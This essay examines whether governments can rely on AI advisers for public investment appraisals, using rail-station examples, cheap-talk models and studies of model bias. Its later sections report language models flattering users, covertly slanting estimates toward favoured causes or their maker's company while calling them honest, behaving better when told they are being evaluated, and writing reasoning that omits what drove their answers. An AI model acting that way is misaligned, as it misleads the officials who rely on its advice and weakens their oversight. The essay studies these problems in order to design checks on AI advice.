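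*Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the British Association for Project Management (APM), reports that the system accurately forecast red-flag overspending 69% of the time, compared with 3% for random flags. As with Assure Assist's 92.5%, the 69% could be the share of warnings that were right or the share of real problems that the system caught. Random flags are also a weak baseline, since no competent project manager assigns warnings at random.

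Earned-value tracking, a standard method that needs only a spreadsheet, would be a better comparison. It compares the money spent with the budgeted value of the work completed. Suppose the station contractor has spent £300m on work the budget priced at £240m. If the rest of the work overruns at the same rate, the £1,000m programme will cost £1,000m × 300 ÷ 240 = £1,250m. Ian Heptinstall, a reader of the APM article, asked how the AI system compared with this method, since both seemed to use the same information. The article has no answer to his question, so the 69% doesn't show that Hong Kong needed AI.

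One of APM's own examples shows the same thing. The system gave a red flag to a project that had spent 1% of its money after 29% of its planned time. A manager who compared the spending with the schedule would have been worried too. But when senior officials have hundreds of projects to watch, an automatic check can still save them a lot of time.

The developers later trained a neural network, a more flexible kind of statistical model, to predict a project's final cost from its progress, its planned duration and the share of its budget already spent. *AI in action* (2022), by Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that helped to develop the system, found that the automated system was as accurate as the best human cost estimates. That is useful for monitoring projects, but the network needs spending and progress data that don't exist when a minister is deciding whether to build.

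APM reports that the network's error was 8% on the cost of the whole portfolio. The error on a single project could be much larger, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the total. In a portfolio of 100 equally large projects with independent errors, a typical error of 80% on each project would produce a typical error of 8% on the total.

Hong Kong's projects are unusual in finishing 15% under budget on average. APM credits the AI tools with improving budget allocations by 10%, worth nearly €1.5bn a year. Some of this gain may have come from cutting overly generous budgets, which officials could have done with reference class forecasting alone.

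### Newer tests of machine learning and language models

Mariani and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks predicted figures such as a project's cost or duration more accurately than linear regression, a simpler statistical method. Their own algorithm instead uses data on 90 megaprojects to group projects that behave alike, once at the start, again halfway through and again on completion. Managers can see which past projects theirs resembles and whether it has moved into a different group. This might help them choose a reference class, but the method doesn't predict an exact cost, so we can't compare its accuracy with an expert's.

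Most of the evidence on language models comes from forecasts of world events. Researchers usually score these with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

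*Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises how models from 2024 scored on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions on which lower scores are better. The models scored 0.122 when they could see the human crowd's forecasts on market questions and 0.136 when they could not. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. In another test, twelve language models together were as accurate as a crowd of 925 people over three months. So language models had matched ordinary human crowds by 2024. Current models are far stronger, so governments should treat these results as the minimum to expect from AI.

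*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives reasons to expect language models to forecast well. They can combine information on thousands of topics and revise a prediction as soon as news arrives. They already outperform people on some exam-style mathematics and coding problems. Discounting thirty years of a station's benefits is much easier than those problems, so arithmetic is no longer a good reason to prefer human analysts.

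An appraisal also involves deciding which effects to count and how to weigh them. *POLIS-Bench* (2025), a bilingual set of policy tasks for testing language models, reviews earlier tests and concludes that they did not adequately cover weighing trade-offs or assessing social impacts.

A good test would be to give an AI adviser and a team of analysts the same papers from projects approved around 2005, have each predict costs and first-year use, and compare the predictions with the results and with a reference class forecast. But a language model's training data may include those results. If it predicts that the Channel Tunnel will attract far fewer passengers than planned, the prediction may come from published accounts of what happened. The testers would have to use projects whose results nobody has published, or record predictions for new projects and wait for the results.

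### Why billion-pound projects are harder

An AI adviser that makes good forecasts about ordinary roads or next month's news could still do badly on a billion-pound railway, partly because there are few examples to learn from. Flyvbjerg and Bester spent more than 20 years building their dataset, and only 327 of its 2,062 projects have figures for both costs and benefits. With only a few dozen examples, a flexible model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns.

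Rare disasters also greatly raise the average overrun. The Sydney Opera House holds the record, at 1,400%. If 99 of 100 projects overrun by 10% and one overruns by 1,400%, the average overrun is about 24%. But a random sample of 18 projects has an 82% chance of missing the disaster, in which case the sample average is 10%. An AI adviser could forecast the other 99 projects almost perfectly and still fail to predict the overrun that costs the government most.

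Conditions also change. Between the Swedish plans of 2010 and 2014, the country's construction cost index rose by 14% while general prices rose by 5%. A model trained on older projects wouldn't have predicted this. Better forecasting can also make old data misleading, as the British official's remark about excessive adjustments suggests. Once a department starts to budget realistically, it will overrun by less than it did in the past.

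AI advisers can improve only as quickly as the results of their advice arrive, which is slow for large public investments. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes training language models to forecast by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This works well when the outcomes are known soon. A railway's benefits may take 60 years, although early results are often a good guide to later ones. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and after 20 years it still had not caught up with the forecasts. A government could therefore begin to judge an AI adviser on first-year traffic, but even that comes many years after the decision.

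Project promoters write much of the material a language model can learn from about public investment. Their business cases and press releases describe the results they hope for, and far fewer documents record the actual results. A model trained on thousands of optimistic business cases may therefore produce another optimistic one, even if it invents no facts. Statistical models trained on final costs are less affected, but their data depend on what managers choose to release. Flyvbjerg and Bester rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data they found because the quality was too poor.

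Hong Kong's officials dealt with part of this problem during the road study by designing a standard form for recording each project's estimates and final results. The road projects in that study took 8.9 years on average, so officials would typically have to wait almost nine years to record the final results of a project that started when the form came into use.

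## What can the adviser know or hide that the official cannot see?

Governments relied on advice they couldn't inspect long before they had AI. Kaiser gives the example of Georgia, where neither the finance ministry nor independent reviewers see the spreadsheets behind outsourced cost-benefit analyses. Officials there also can't reuse the results to evaluate the project later.

Suppose consultants estimate in a report to a ministry that the station programme's benefits are £70m a year. The ministry can work out the switching value, the value of an assumption at which an option stops being worth its cost, as about £54m a year. But without the consultants' spreadsheet, it can't tell how small a drop in passenger numbers would reduce the benefits to £54m. It also can't tell whether £70m was a cautious estimate or the highest figure the consultants could defend.

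In this example, the adviser knows things relevant to the decision that the official does not (information asymmetry), and the advice promotes something different from what the official wants (preference divergence). *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) takes both terms from the study of expert government agencies and applies them to AI systems, with administrative law as a possible remedy. Either problem is manageable alone, because an uninformed official can trust advice that promotes the official's own goals, and a well-informed official can correct slanted advice. Together, the two problems limit how much any advice can achieve.

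### What a biased expert can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this situation. An adviser knows the true state of the world and sends a message to an official, who then acts. The official can't verify the message, which affects their losses only through the action the official takes. In the simplest version, the right action *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the official takes action *a*, the official's loss is (*a* − *s*)² and the adviser's loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)². The adviser therefore always wants an action higher by *b* than the official does, and both know this.

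Suppose the right budget for the stations is between £500m (0 on the scale) and £1,500m (1). Only a rail engineer knows the right figure, and the engineer always wants to spend £100m more than that, so *b* is 0.1. If the official believed any figure the engineer named, the engineer would add £100m. The official would expect this and subtract £100m, so the engineer would add £200m, and so on. The official therefore cannot believe any exact figure the engineer names.

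The official can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the engineer says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at £800m (0.3 on the scale). After "low" the official spends the average of the lower range, £650m, and after "high" the average of the upper range, £1,150m. If the right budget is £700m, the engineer would like £800m. Saying "low" results in a budget £150m below that, and "high" in one £350m above it, so the engineer truthfully says "low".

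The dividing line *t* has to be at the point where the engineer doesn't mind which message to send. The engineer's ideal budget there, *t* + *b*, must be halfway between the two budgets that the official would choose:

*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t* ÷ 2 + (1 + *t*) ÷ 2], so *t* = ½ − 2*b* = 0.3

A third message wouldn't be credible. An equation in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) implies that each range must be 4*b*, or 0.4 here, longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, the three ranges would total at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available.

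When the official knows only that the right action lies in a range of length *L*, the average squared error is *L*² ÷ 12. With two messages, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or about 0.031. With no advice, it is 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.083. If the engineer sets the budget, it is always wrong by 0.1, so the loss is 0.010. The typical error is about £289m with no advice, £176m with advice and £100m if the engineer decides. The same formulas give the results for other levels of bias.

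| Adviser's bias *b* | Credible messages | Official's loss with advice | Official's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

These are the best results that advice can achieve. It is always possible that the official ignores the adviser and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing useful. Both would do better if the official could learn the exact figure instead of a vague one.

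### When handing over the decision works better

The last two columns illustrate a result from *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) that an official does better to hand the decision to a better-informed adviser than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them isn't too large relative to the official's own uncertainty. An engineer who controls the budget uses all their knowledge but overspends by £100m every time, whereas an official who keeps control is right on average but must rely on a report of only "low" or "high". In this example, handing over the decision is better until *b* reaches about 0.29.

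Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the official worse off, unless the conflict of interest with the adviser is extreme. This is probably because an adviser who fears a veto starts to slant the proposals again.

All this assumes that the official knows the size of the bias. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to want 0.4 too much or 0.4 too little. The bias is zero on average, but letting this adviser decide leads to an expected loss of 0.16, nearly twice the loss from having no advice. The expected loss from delegating is the average of *b*², and for a given average bias, uncertainty about *b* always raises it.

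The argument for handing over control is also weaker when the choice is yes or no. Suppose a project's net value is equally likely to be anywhere between −£300m and £500m, and the adviser recommends approval whenever it is above −£100m. Recommended projects are worth £200m on average and the others −£200m, so a minister with no other information about them should follow every recommendation. That yields an average of £150m per proposal, compared with £100m from approving everything and £156m from approving only projects with a positive net value. The same projects would go ahead if the adviser made the decisions, so the minister would gain nothing by handing over control. In either case, one in six approved projects would have a negative net value.

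### Formal and real authority

The minister in that example has the right to decide but never changes the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out what several possible projects are worth. A superior who succeeds picks the one that is best for her. A superior who fails approves whatever the subordinate proposes, even though some of those projects will be poor choices, because one she picked without that information might be much worse.

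Before the cost of her own research, the superior's expected benefit is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

Here *E* is the chance that she informs herself, *e* is the chance that the subordinate does, and *B* is the value of her best project. On average, the subordinate's favourite project gives her a share *α* of that value.

Suppose the superior is a ministry and the subordinate is an AI adviser, with *B* = £300m, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.8. If the ministry's analysts inform themselves in 20% of cases, the expected benefit is about £233m, and the adviser has real authority over 72% of decisions. If the ministry cuts its analysts until they inform themselves in only 5% of cases, the expected benefit falls to £220m. The savings on salaries might justify that £13m loss, but the loss would be £29m if *α* were actually 0.4. A ministry with few analysts would struggle to find out which value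 of *α* is correct.

According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates gain real authority when, among other things, their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. AI could add to the overload if it lets promoters submit more and longer business cases to the same number of officials.

### How a model differs from a human expert

Economists designed these theories for people, and some parts don't fit AI advisers. One of Aghion and Tirole's main arguments for giving up formal authority is that subordinates work harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them. A language model can read the same 300-page business case whoever has the final say, so this argument mostly doesn't apply. The risk of losing fees, promotion and reputation also discourages consultants from giving bad advice, but a model has no pay or career to lose. The company that sells the model has a reputation to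 protect, but a mistaken benefit forecast may take decades to come to light.

Officials can also ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one detail, such as the promoter's name, and compare the answers. A consultant would notice the repetition. Officials can run many copies of a model at once, but two copies can't keep each other honest, because they have the same bias. Wolitzky explains that two advisers with different biases sometimes can, if the official can respond to any disagreement with an action that both dislike.

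Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested how well the theory describes AI by running Sobel and Crawford's game on eight language models. They gave each model the true state, its bias and its payoff rule, asked it to write messages to the receiver, and collected 39,569 messages in total. Under the theory, messages can carry only 18% of the information about the state when the bias is 0.12. The models' messages carried 82%, excluding one model that too often failed to follow the required format.

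The models typically reported the true state plus their bias. In the station example, a model would ask for £800m when the right budget was £700m. An official who knew the bias could subtract it, but one who accepted the figure would overspend by £100m every time. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

Some of the models could have played the game more strategically. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Four models without extended reasoning never did. But vagueness wouldn't have helped the senders in this experiment, because the receiver learned to correct for each sender's habits. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore warn that the results don't show what models would do where vagueness helps the sender.

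The game also gave each model its bias as a number, *b*, but nobody can supply that number when a ministry buys an AI adviser.

### Whose preferences are in the advice?

At least four parties can shape what an AI adviser recommends. A developer trains the model, a vendor (often the same company) turns it into a product, the government agency writes its instructions, and the promoter supplies the project data. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this kind of arrangement "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside company has already set. The organisation can change its own instructions but not the vendor's training.

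Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, used 20 business dilemmas to measure how firm these limits are. Each had one option that fitted the values vendors usually train for and one that favoured cost or profit. In one dilemma, a food company finds contamination that is still legal but rising, and must either halt production or carry on and monitor it. Park asked each model 50 times with no added pressure, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as looming bankruptcy.

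Both commercial models, small versions of GPT and Claude, always chose the first kind of option when there was no pressure. Under pressure, GPT's majority choice switched in 25% of cases and Claude's in 1.7%. Park also compared two versions of Llama, a model whose internal parameters are public. Pressure reversed Llama's preference in 67% of cases before the final training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in 9% afterward.

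Rigidity isn't always a fault, since most governments would want an adviser to keep recommending a halt to contaminated production. A second test is more worrying for public investment. Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in decisions such as budget allocation. The raw model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%; for the trained model, the figures were 28% and 42%. A ministry that uses such a model to rank options may take on priorities that nobody in government chose.

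The agency's own instructions can also change the adviser's judgments. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3,575 company filings while playing different professional roles. Its average score was −0.303 as a risk manager but slightly positive as a credit analyst. A finance ministry might sensibly choose the risk manager role, but that is a policy choice, and an official who sees only the scores won't know that someone made it.

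The promoter's material can also sway a model. *Fin-Bias* (2026) reports that when researchers added fake analyst ratings to investment questions, models followed them in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. A promoter could exploit this deliberately, but an optimistic consultant report submitted in good faith might have a similar effect.

### Flattery

The official can also influence the answer, because language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment on seven families of models in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led them to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) attributes sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer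 answers that match their own views. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became too flattering to be reliable.

In Crawford and Sobel's terms, flattery means that the adviser's bias, *b*, depends on who is asking. A minister who favours the stations and a treasury official who opposes them could both get support for their views from the same model.

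The best experiment on how flattery affects decisions is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included dividing up a portfolio and forecasting the stock market. Participants first stated their initial leaning. Some then discussed the task with a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But chatbot users' decisions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who hadn't used it. They were also more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

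In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. When they made it more flattering, the benefit disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than they would have without a chatbot.

The participants read the chatbot's answers themselves, including the arguments against their view. But if a minister has already announced the stations, officials may ask an AI system to write the strongest case for building them, and any objections it raises may not reach the minister.

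### Favoured firms and technologies

A model can also favour certain options no matter who asks. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether 11 models favoured AI itself. When asked for investment ideas with no mention of AI, the models included it in 41% of their lists. That alone doesn't show bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear. A second experiment took real job records from the US Department of Labor and replaced an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, leaving all other details the same. The models' salary estimates rose by 10%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid only 2.7% more.

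The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than salaries for similar jobs outside AI. Overstating the benefits of a project as large as the stations by 7.5% would add about £97m to its net value. If an AI adviser favoured a national data centre to a similar degree, it could rank the data centre above the stations. No test has yet measured this bias in public investment appraisals.

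Other studies found slants that could affect state investment funds and procurement. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that most of the models tested preferred large companies when analysing investments, which could lead an adviser to overlook good small ones. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each named the same brand in a category in 70% to 76% of answers, even when the researchers reworded the question. That brand may sometimes be the best choice. But if several ministries used the same model to draw up supplier lists, the same firm could benefit each time.

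### Influence that the answer doesn't disclose

An official could correct for a slant that the adviser admitted. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether models admit it. They asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and took each model's median answer as a threshold. They then repeated the question with a note about a bet. In one version, an estimate above the threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one below it would send the money to a bad cause. The other version swapped the causes. Both asked for the most accurate estimate.

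A model that ignored the bet would land on the "good" side about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, a bias score of 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no influence. GPT-5.6 scored lowest of the leading models, at 0.16, which corresponds to 58%.

In one example, a good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the number of spots at below 40 million. Its written reasoning went from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing the answer as honest. Gemini and Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for an answer that helped the good cause. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore help an official detect this bias in some models, but could give false confidence in others.

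An investment appraisal also has a threshold. The stations are worth building if their annual benefits exceed £54m, and that figure depends on dozens of uncertain assumptions. If training had given a model a preference for railways, it could adjust several of these assumptions slightly, each within a defensible range, until the project passed.

Betley and colleagues also found a commercial slant. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes them, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such slant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight slant against Google. A ministry should be careful about asking a model whether to invest in the company that made it.

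Many of the biases were small, and the experiments didn't include high-stakes work. Betley and colleagues also warn against using the scores to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude. Their results concern values that emerged from ordinary training, so they don't show how well a model could conceal an objective that someone had planted.

Anthropic's standard instructions for its Claude app cut the bias of two Claude models by more than half, but did not make the models' reasoning more transparent about the bias that remained. Telling a model not to give a biased answer helped with some versions but barely helped with another.

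A ministry that tells a model it is being tested could measure less bias than it will get in daily use. When Betley and colleagues added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost all the models. This doesn't prove deception, because the sentence may simply have made the models more careful.

### When the adviser's aims are unknown

Since the size and direction of the bias vary with the model, the question and the wording, a government may have to decide how far to rely on an adviser without knowing *b*. Even an unbiased adviser may not deserve unlimited authority. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) explains that delegating every possible decision makes sense only with "total trust", which means that whenever officials learn that the adviser expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, they expect at least that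 amount too. An adviser that forecasts rail costs well but dam costs badly fails this condition, although a government could still rely on it for railways.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies the harder case, in which the AI may want either to help or to harm. Its example is medical, but the same arithmetic applies to public projects. Suppose a ministry has proposals for 100 village bridges and knows from past programmes that 40 of them are worth building. Building a good bridge gains one point, and building a bad one loses one. If the ministry could not tell which were which, it would build none.

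The ministry now lets an AI adviser use one new fact, whether a village has a school. Of the 100 villages, 40 have one. At best, the villages with schools are exactly the ones that need bridges, the AI reports this, and the ministry gains 40 points. At worst, the AI falsely reports that none of these 40 villages needs a bridge and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. The ministry then builds 60 useless bridges and loses 60 points. Checking the report against past programmes won't expose the lie, because the report still implies the correct total of 40 villages that need bridges. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the ministry should use the AI only if it were more than 60% sure that the AI was honest.

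Fudenberg and Liang's solution is to limit how many cases the AI can affect. Suppose only 25 of the 100 bridges are worth building, and the ministry gives the AI only a fact that separates one village from the other 99. A false report can then cause at most one bad bridge, though an honest AI can't help with more than one either. As the ministry becomes more confident in the AI, it can let it affect more cases. This suits a programme of many small schemes, but a ministry can't limit its risk this way when deciding whether to build a single £1bn railway.

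## How can officials check a recommendation they could not have produced?

Checking a recommendation often takes less skill than producing it. An official who could not have designed the station programme can still open a report the AI adviser cites and see whether it contains the figure the adviser attributes to it. Other parts of the recommendation are harder to check, and some are impossible to check until the new stations open.

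Suppose an AI adviser recommends the £1,000m refurbishment because it expects benefits of £70m a year. Its case contains five kinds of claim.

| Part of the recommendation | Example | Who can check it before construction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and sources | Passengers make 100 million journeys a year through these stations | Any official who can open the source |
| Calculations | The benefits are worth £1,287m today | Any analyst with the spreadsheet can check the arithmetic, but only an expert can judge whether the formulas fit the problem |
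| Forecasts | The work will cost £1,000m | Experts can judge whether it is plausible, but nobody can confirm it |
| Options left out | The list has no cheap option with only new lifts and signs | Experts and passengers can suggest missing options, but nobody can prove that the list is complete |
| Value judgements | A benefit in 30 years counts for 36% as much as one today | Nobody can prove it right, but officials can find out who chose it and whether it changes the answer |

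### Facts and calculations

Tracing sources is the easiest check, and it matters because a language model can cite a genuine report for a figure that isn't in it. For each figure they trace, officials need to find it in the source and confirm its date, its unit and what it measures. Checking only a random sample can miss every error. If a business case cites 400 figures and 22 are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of missing all 22. Officials should therefore trace every figure that could change the decision, and sample only the rest.

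To check the calculations, officials need the adviser's spreadsheet or code as well as its results. An analyst can then rebuild the main sum separately, which takes minutes for the stations. This catches arithmetic errors, but not a correct sum that answers the wrong question. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British civil service's guidance on checking analysis, therefore calls for both verification that a model does what its designers specified and validation that it suits its purpose. If the station spreadsheet credited every journey with a two-minute saving, it would be wrong even if the arithmetic were right, because passengers who only change trains never walk to the street. Someone who knows how people use stations would notice that sooner than a spreadsheet expert.

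### How wrong can the assumptions be?

Few ministries have time to investigate every assumption, so officials need to know which ones could change the decision. HM Treasury tells analysts to calculate switching values at least for the preferred option. At a discount rate of 3.5%, £1 a year for 30 years is worth £18.39 today. The station programme therefore breaks even at either of these values:

Annual benefits = £1,000m ÷ 18.39 = £54.4m, or 22% below the estimate

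Cost = £70m × 18.39 = £1,287m, or 29% above the estimate

It also breaks even if the department spends the money now and the benefits start just over seven years late.

Each of these margins assumes that everything else goes to plan. If benefits fall 10% short and costs also rise by 16%, the programme already fails.

The £70m is the product of several estimates. Suppose these are 100 million journeys a year, two minutes saved per journey, and a value to the passenger of 35p per minute. With the other two unchanged, the programme fails if there are fewer than 78 million journeys, if each passenger saves less than 93 seconds, or if a minute is worth less than 27p. If all three turn out 8% lower than estimated, the net value drops from £287m to less than £3m.

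Officials can now decide what to check most closely. Ticket gates already count today's passengers, and an engineer can work out the new walking time from the drawings. The number of passengers in 20 years is much less certain, so an outside expert should spend most of their time on that forecast.

Officials can also compare the switching value for cost with overruns in a reference class of similar projects. The 29% margin is smaller than the average overrun for either buildings or rail in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, so it is not very reassuring unless the £1,000m already allows for optimism bias. An official can make this comparison in an afternoon without understanding how the adviser reached its forecast. If the adviser expects a much smaller overrun than the reference class average, it should explain what makes these stations different, and engineers can judge the explanation.

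### Missing options and value judgements

HM Treasury wants a broad long list because a narrow one can leave out the best option. Officials are more likely to find what the adviser's list lacks if they ask a few engineers, station staff and passengers to write their own list before they see it, since people who have seen fifteen sensible options tend to think of variations on them. If the group proposes new lifts and signs for £50m and the adviser never considered this, officials can ask it to appraise that option on the same assumptions as the others.

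Evidence cannot settle a value judgement, but officials can use switching values to check whether they need to settle it. The stations have a positive net value at any constant discount rate below about 5.7%, so people who disagree about whether the rate should be 3% or 3.5% can still agree on the stations.

An adviser could reverse the recommendation by applying income weights without saying so. Under the Treasury's formula, benefits to a group with a median income 21% above the national median get a weight of 0.78. If the stations' passengers have that median income and analysts leave the costs unweighted, the net value falls to zero.

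### Asking again in different words

A good recommendation shouldn't depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question. Officials can submit the station case 20 times, shuffling the options and rewording the instructions. If the AI ranks refurbishment first in 19 runs, the order and wording hardly matter. If it ranks refurbishment first in 11 runs and a rival option first in the other nine, the ranking is close to a coin toss, even though each answer may sound confident.

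*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

We would expect much of that drop by chance. A model that has a 97% chance of answering each of four unrelated questions correctly will get all four right 89% of the time. An appraisal can have hundreds of steps, and even if each step is 99.9% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of 200 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in the experiment, so officials should take particular care with numbers that an adviser has read off a map, chart or engineering drawing.

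Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same 15 handwritten exam papers twice, a week apart. The two sets of marks had an agreement score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and no paper moved to a different grade. But the two sets matched each other more closely than they matched the human graders' marks. An adviser that overestimates passenger numbers by 30% every time would pass a consistency test.

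Passing one consistency test doesn't guarantee passing another. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those of language models. People gave matching answers to reworded questions about 85% of the time, and eight of the nine models did so every time. On a separate question, reversing the order of the answer options shifted a Mistral model's responses by 10.6 percentage points and people's by 4.4. Responses from OpenAI and Qwen models hardly changed.

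Officials should also test the adviser by changing inputs that ought to affect its recommendation. If they halve the number of passengers in the file and the adviser still recommends the stations just as strongly, its answer doesn't depend on the evidence it cites.

### Testing the adviser on finished projects

Officials can measure the adviser's accuracy with a back-test. The adviser forecasts the results of finished projects from their original papers, and officials compare its accuracy with that of a reference class forecast. The main obstacle is that a language model's training data may include the results.

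The AQuA Book's safeguard is to test a model on data that played no part in its design, but a ministry that rents a language model doesn't know everything in the model's training data. The ministry can remove the names from the papers, ask the model to identify each project and discard those it identifies correctly. It can also ask for a project's final cost without supplying any papers. A correct answer probably comes from the training data. Another warning sign is a sharp drop in accuracy for projects that finished after the training data ends.

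Results from only a few projects are hard to interpret. If each project were a coin flip, the adviser's forecast would still beat the reference class on at least 14 of 20 projects about 6% of the time. A department that tests several advisers is more likely to see at least one do this well by luck. Winning on 15 of 20 would be more convincing, since the probability of doing at least that well by chance is only 2%.

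A back-test also covers only approved projects, because proposals that ministers turned down have no actual costs or passenger numbers to compare with a forecast. If the adviser recommends a kind of scheme that the government has always rejected, its record on approved projects may be little help in judging whether it is right.

### Planting errors

Officials can test how well they check a business case by adding deliberate mistakes to a copy of it. In a similar exercise, staff at Britain's energy department train on a "purposefully sabotaged model" to learn how the department records and monitors its checks, according to the Government Analysis Function.

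Analysts can use the same method to estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose an analyst plants 20 errors in the station case, and reviewers find 15 of them along with nine genuine ones. They caught 75% of the planted errors. If the genuine ones are equally easy to find, the case contained about 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 of them, so about three remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which would leave between one and nine genuine errors.

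Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the ones that matter. Reviewers who find every misplaced decimal point may still miss a cost in the wrong year's prices, a passenger counted twice or a good option left off the list. Reviewers who know about the test will probably look harder than usual. Those who find an error must also be willing to reject the recommendation because of it.

A ministry can use planted errors to learn whether AI improves its reviews. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* says that evaluators have done few studies of this kind, and suggests giving an AI system to a random group of staff. If half the reviewers work with an AI assistant and half without, the ministry can compare how many planted errors each half catches.

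### Asking a second model

Having another AI system review the first one's work is cheap and quick, but it helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same error only 1% of the time. In general, when each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*,

chance that both miss an error = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

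With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent models.

Real models do make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

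These experiments used test questions and job applications, so they don't measure how often two models would misjudge the same railway. But officials have good reason to expect some shared errors, because rival companies train their models on many of the same documents, including promoters' optimistic business cases.

A less thorough checker can be more useful if it misses different errors from the model. If the model misses 10% of errors, an engineer who misses 30%, independently of the model, would cut the share that both miss to 3%. A second model that misses only 10%, but often the same errors as the first, would leave 5.5%. A ministry can measure this overlap for its own work by planting errors and counting those that every reviewer misses.

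### The adviser's stated reasons

Language models can explain their recommendations at length, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are useful when they contain an argument that officials can check, but they are much weaker evidence of what led the model to its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude Opus 4.6's giraffe estimate in the 2026 betting experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that newer models still have this problem.

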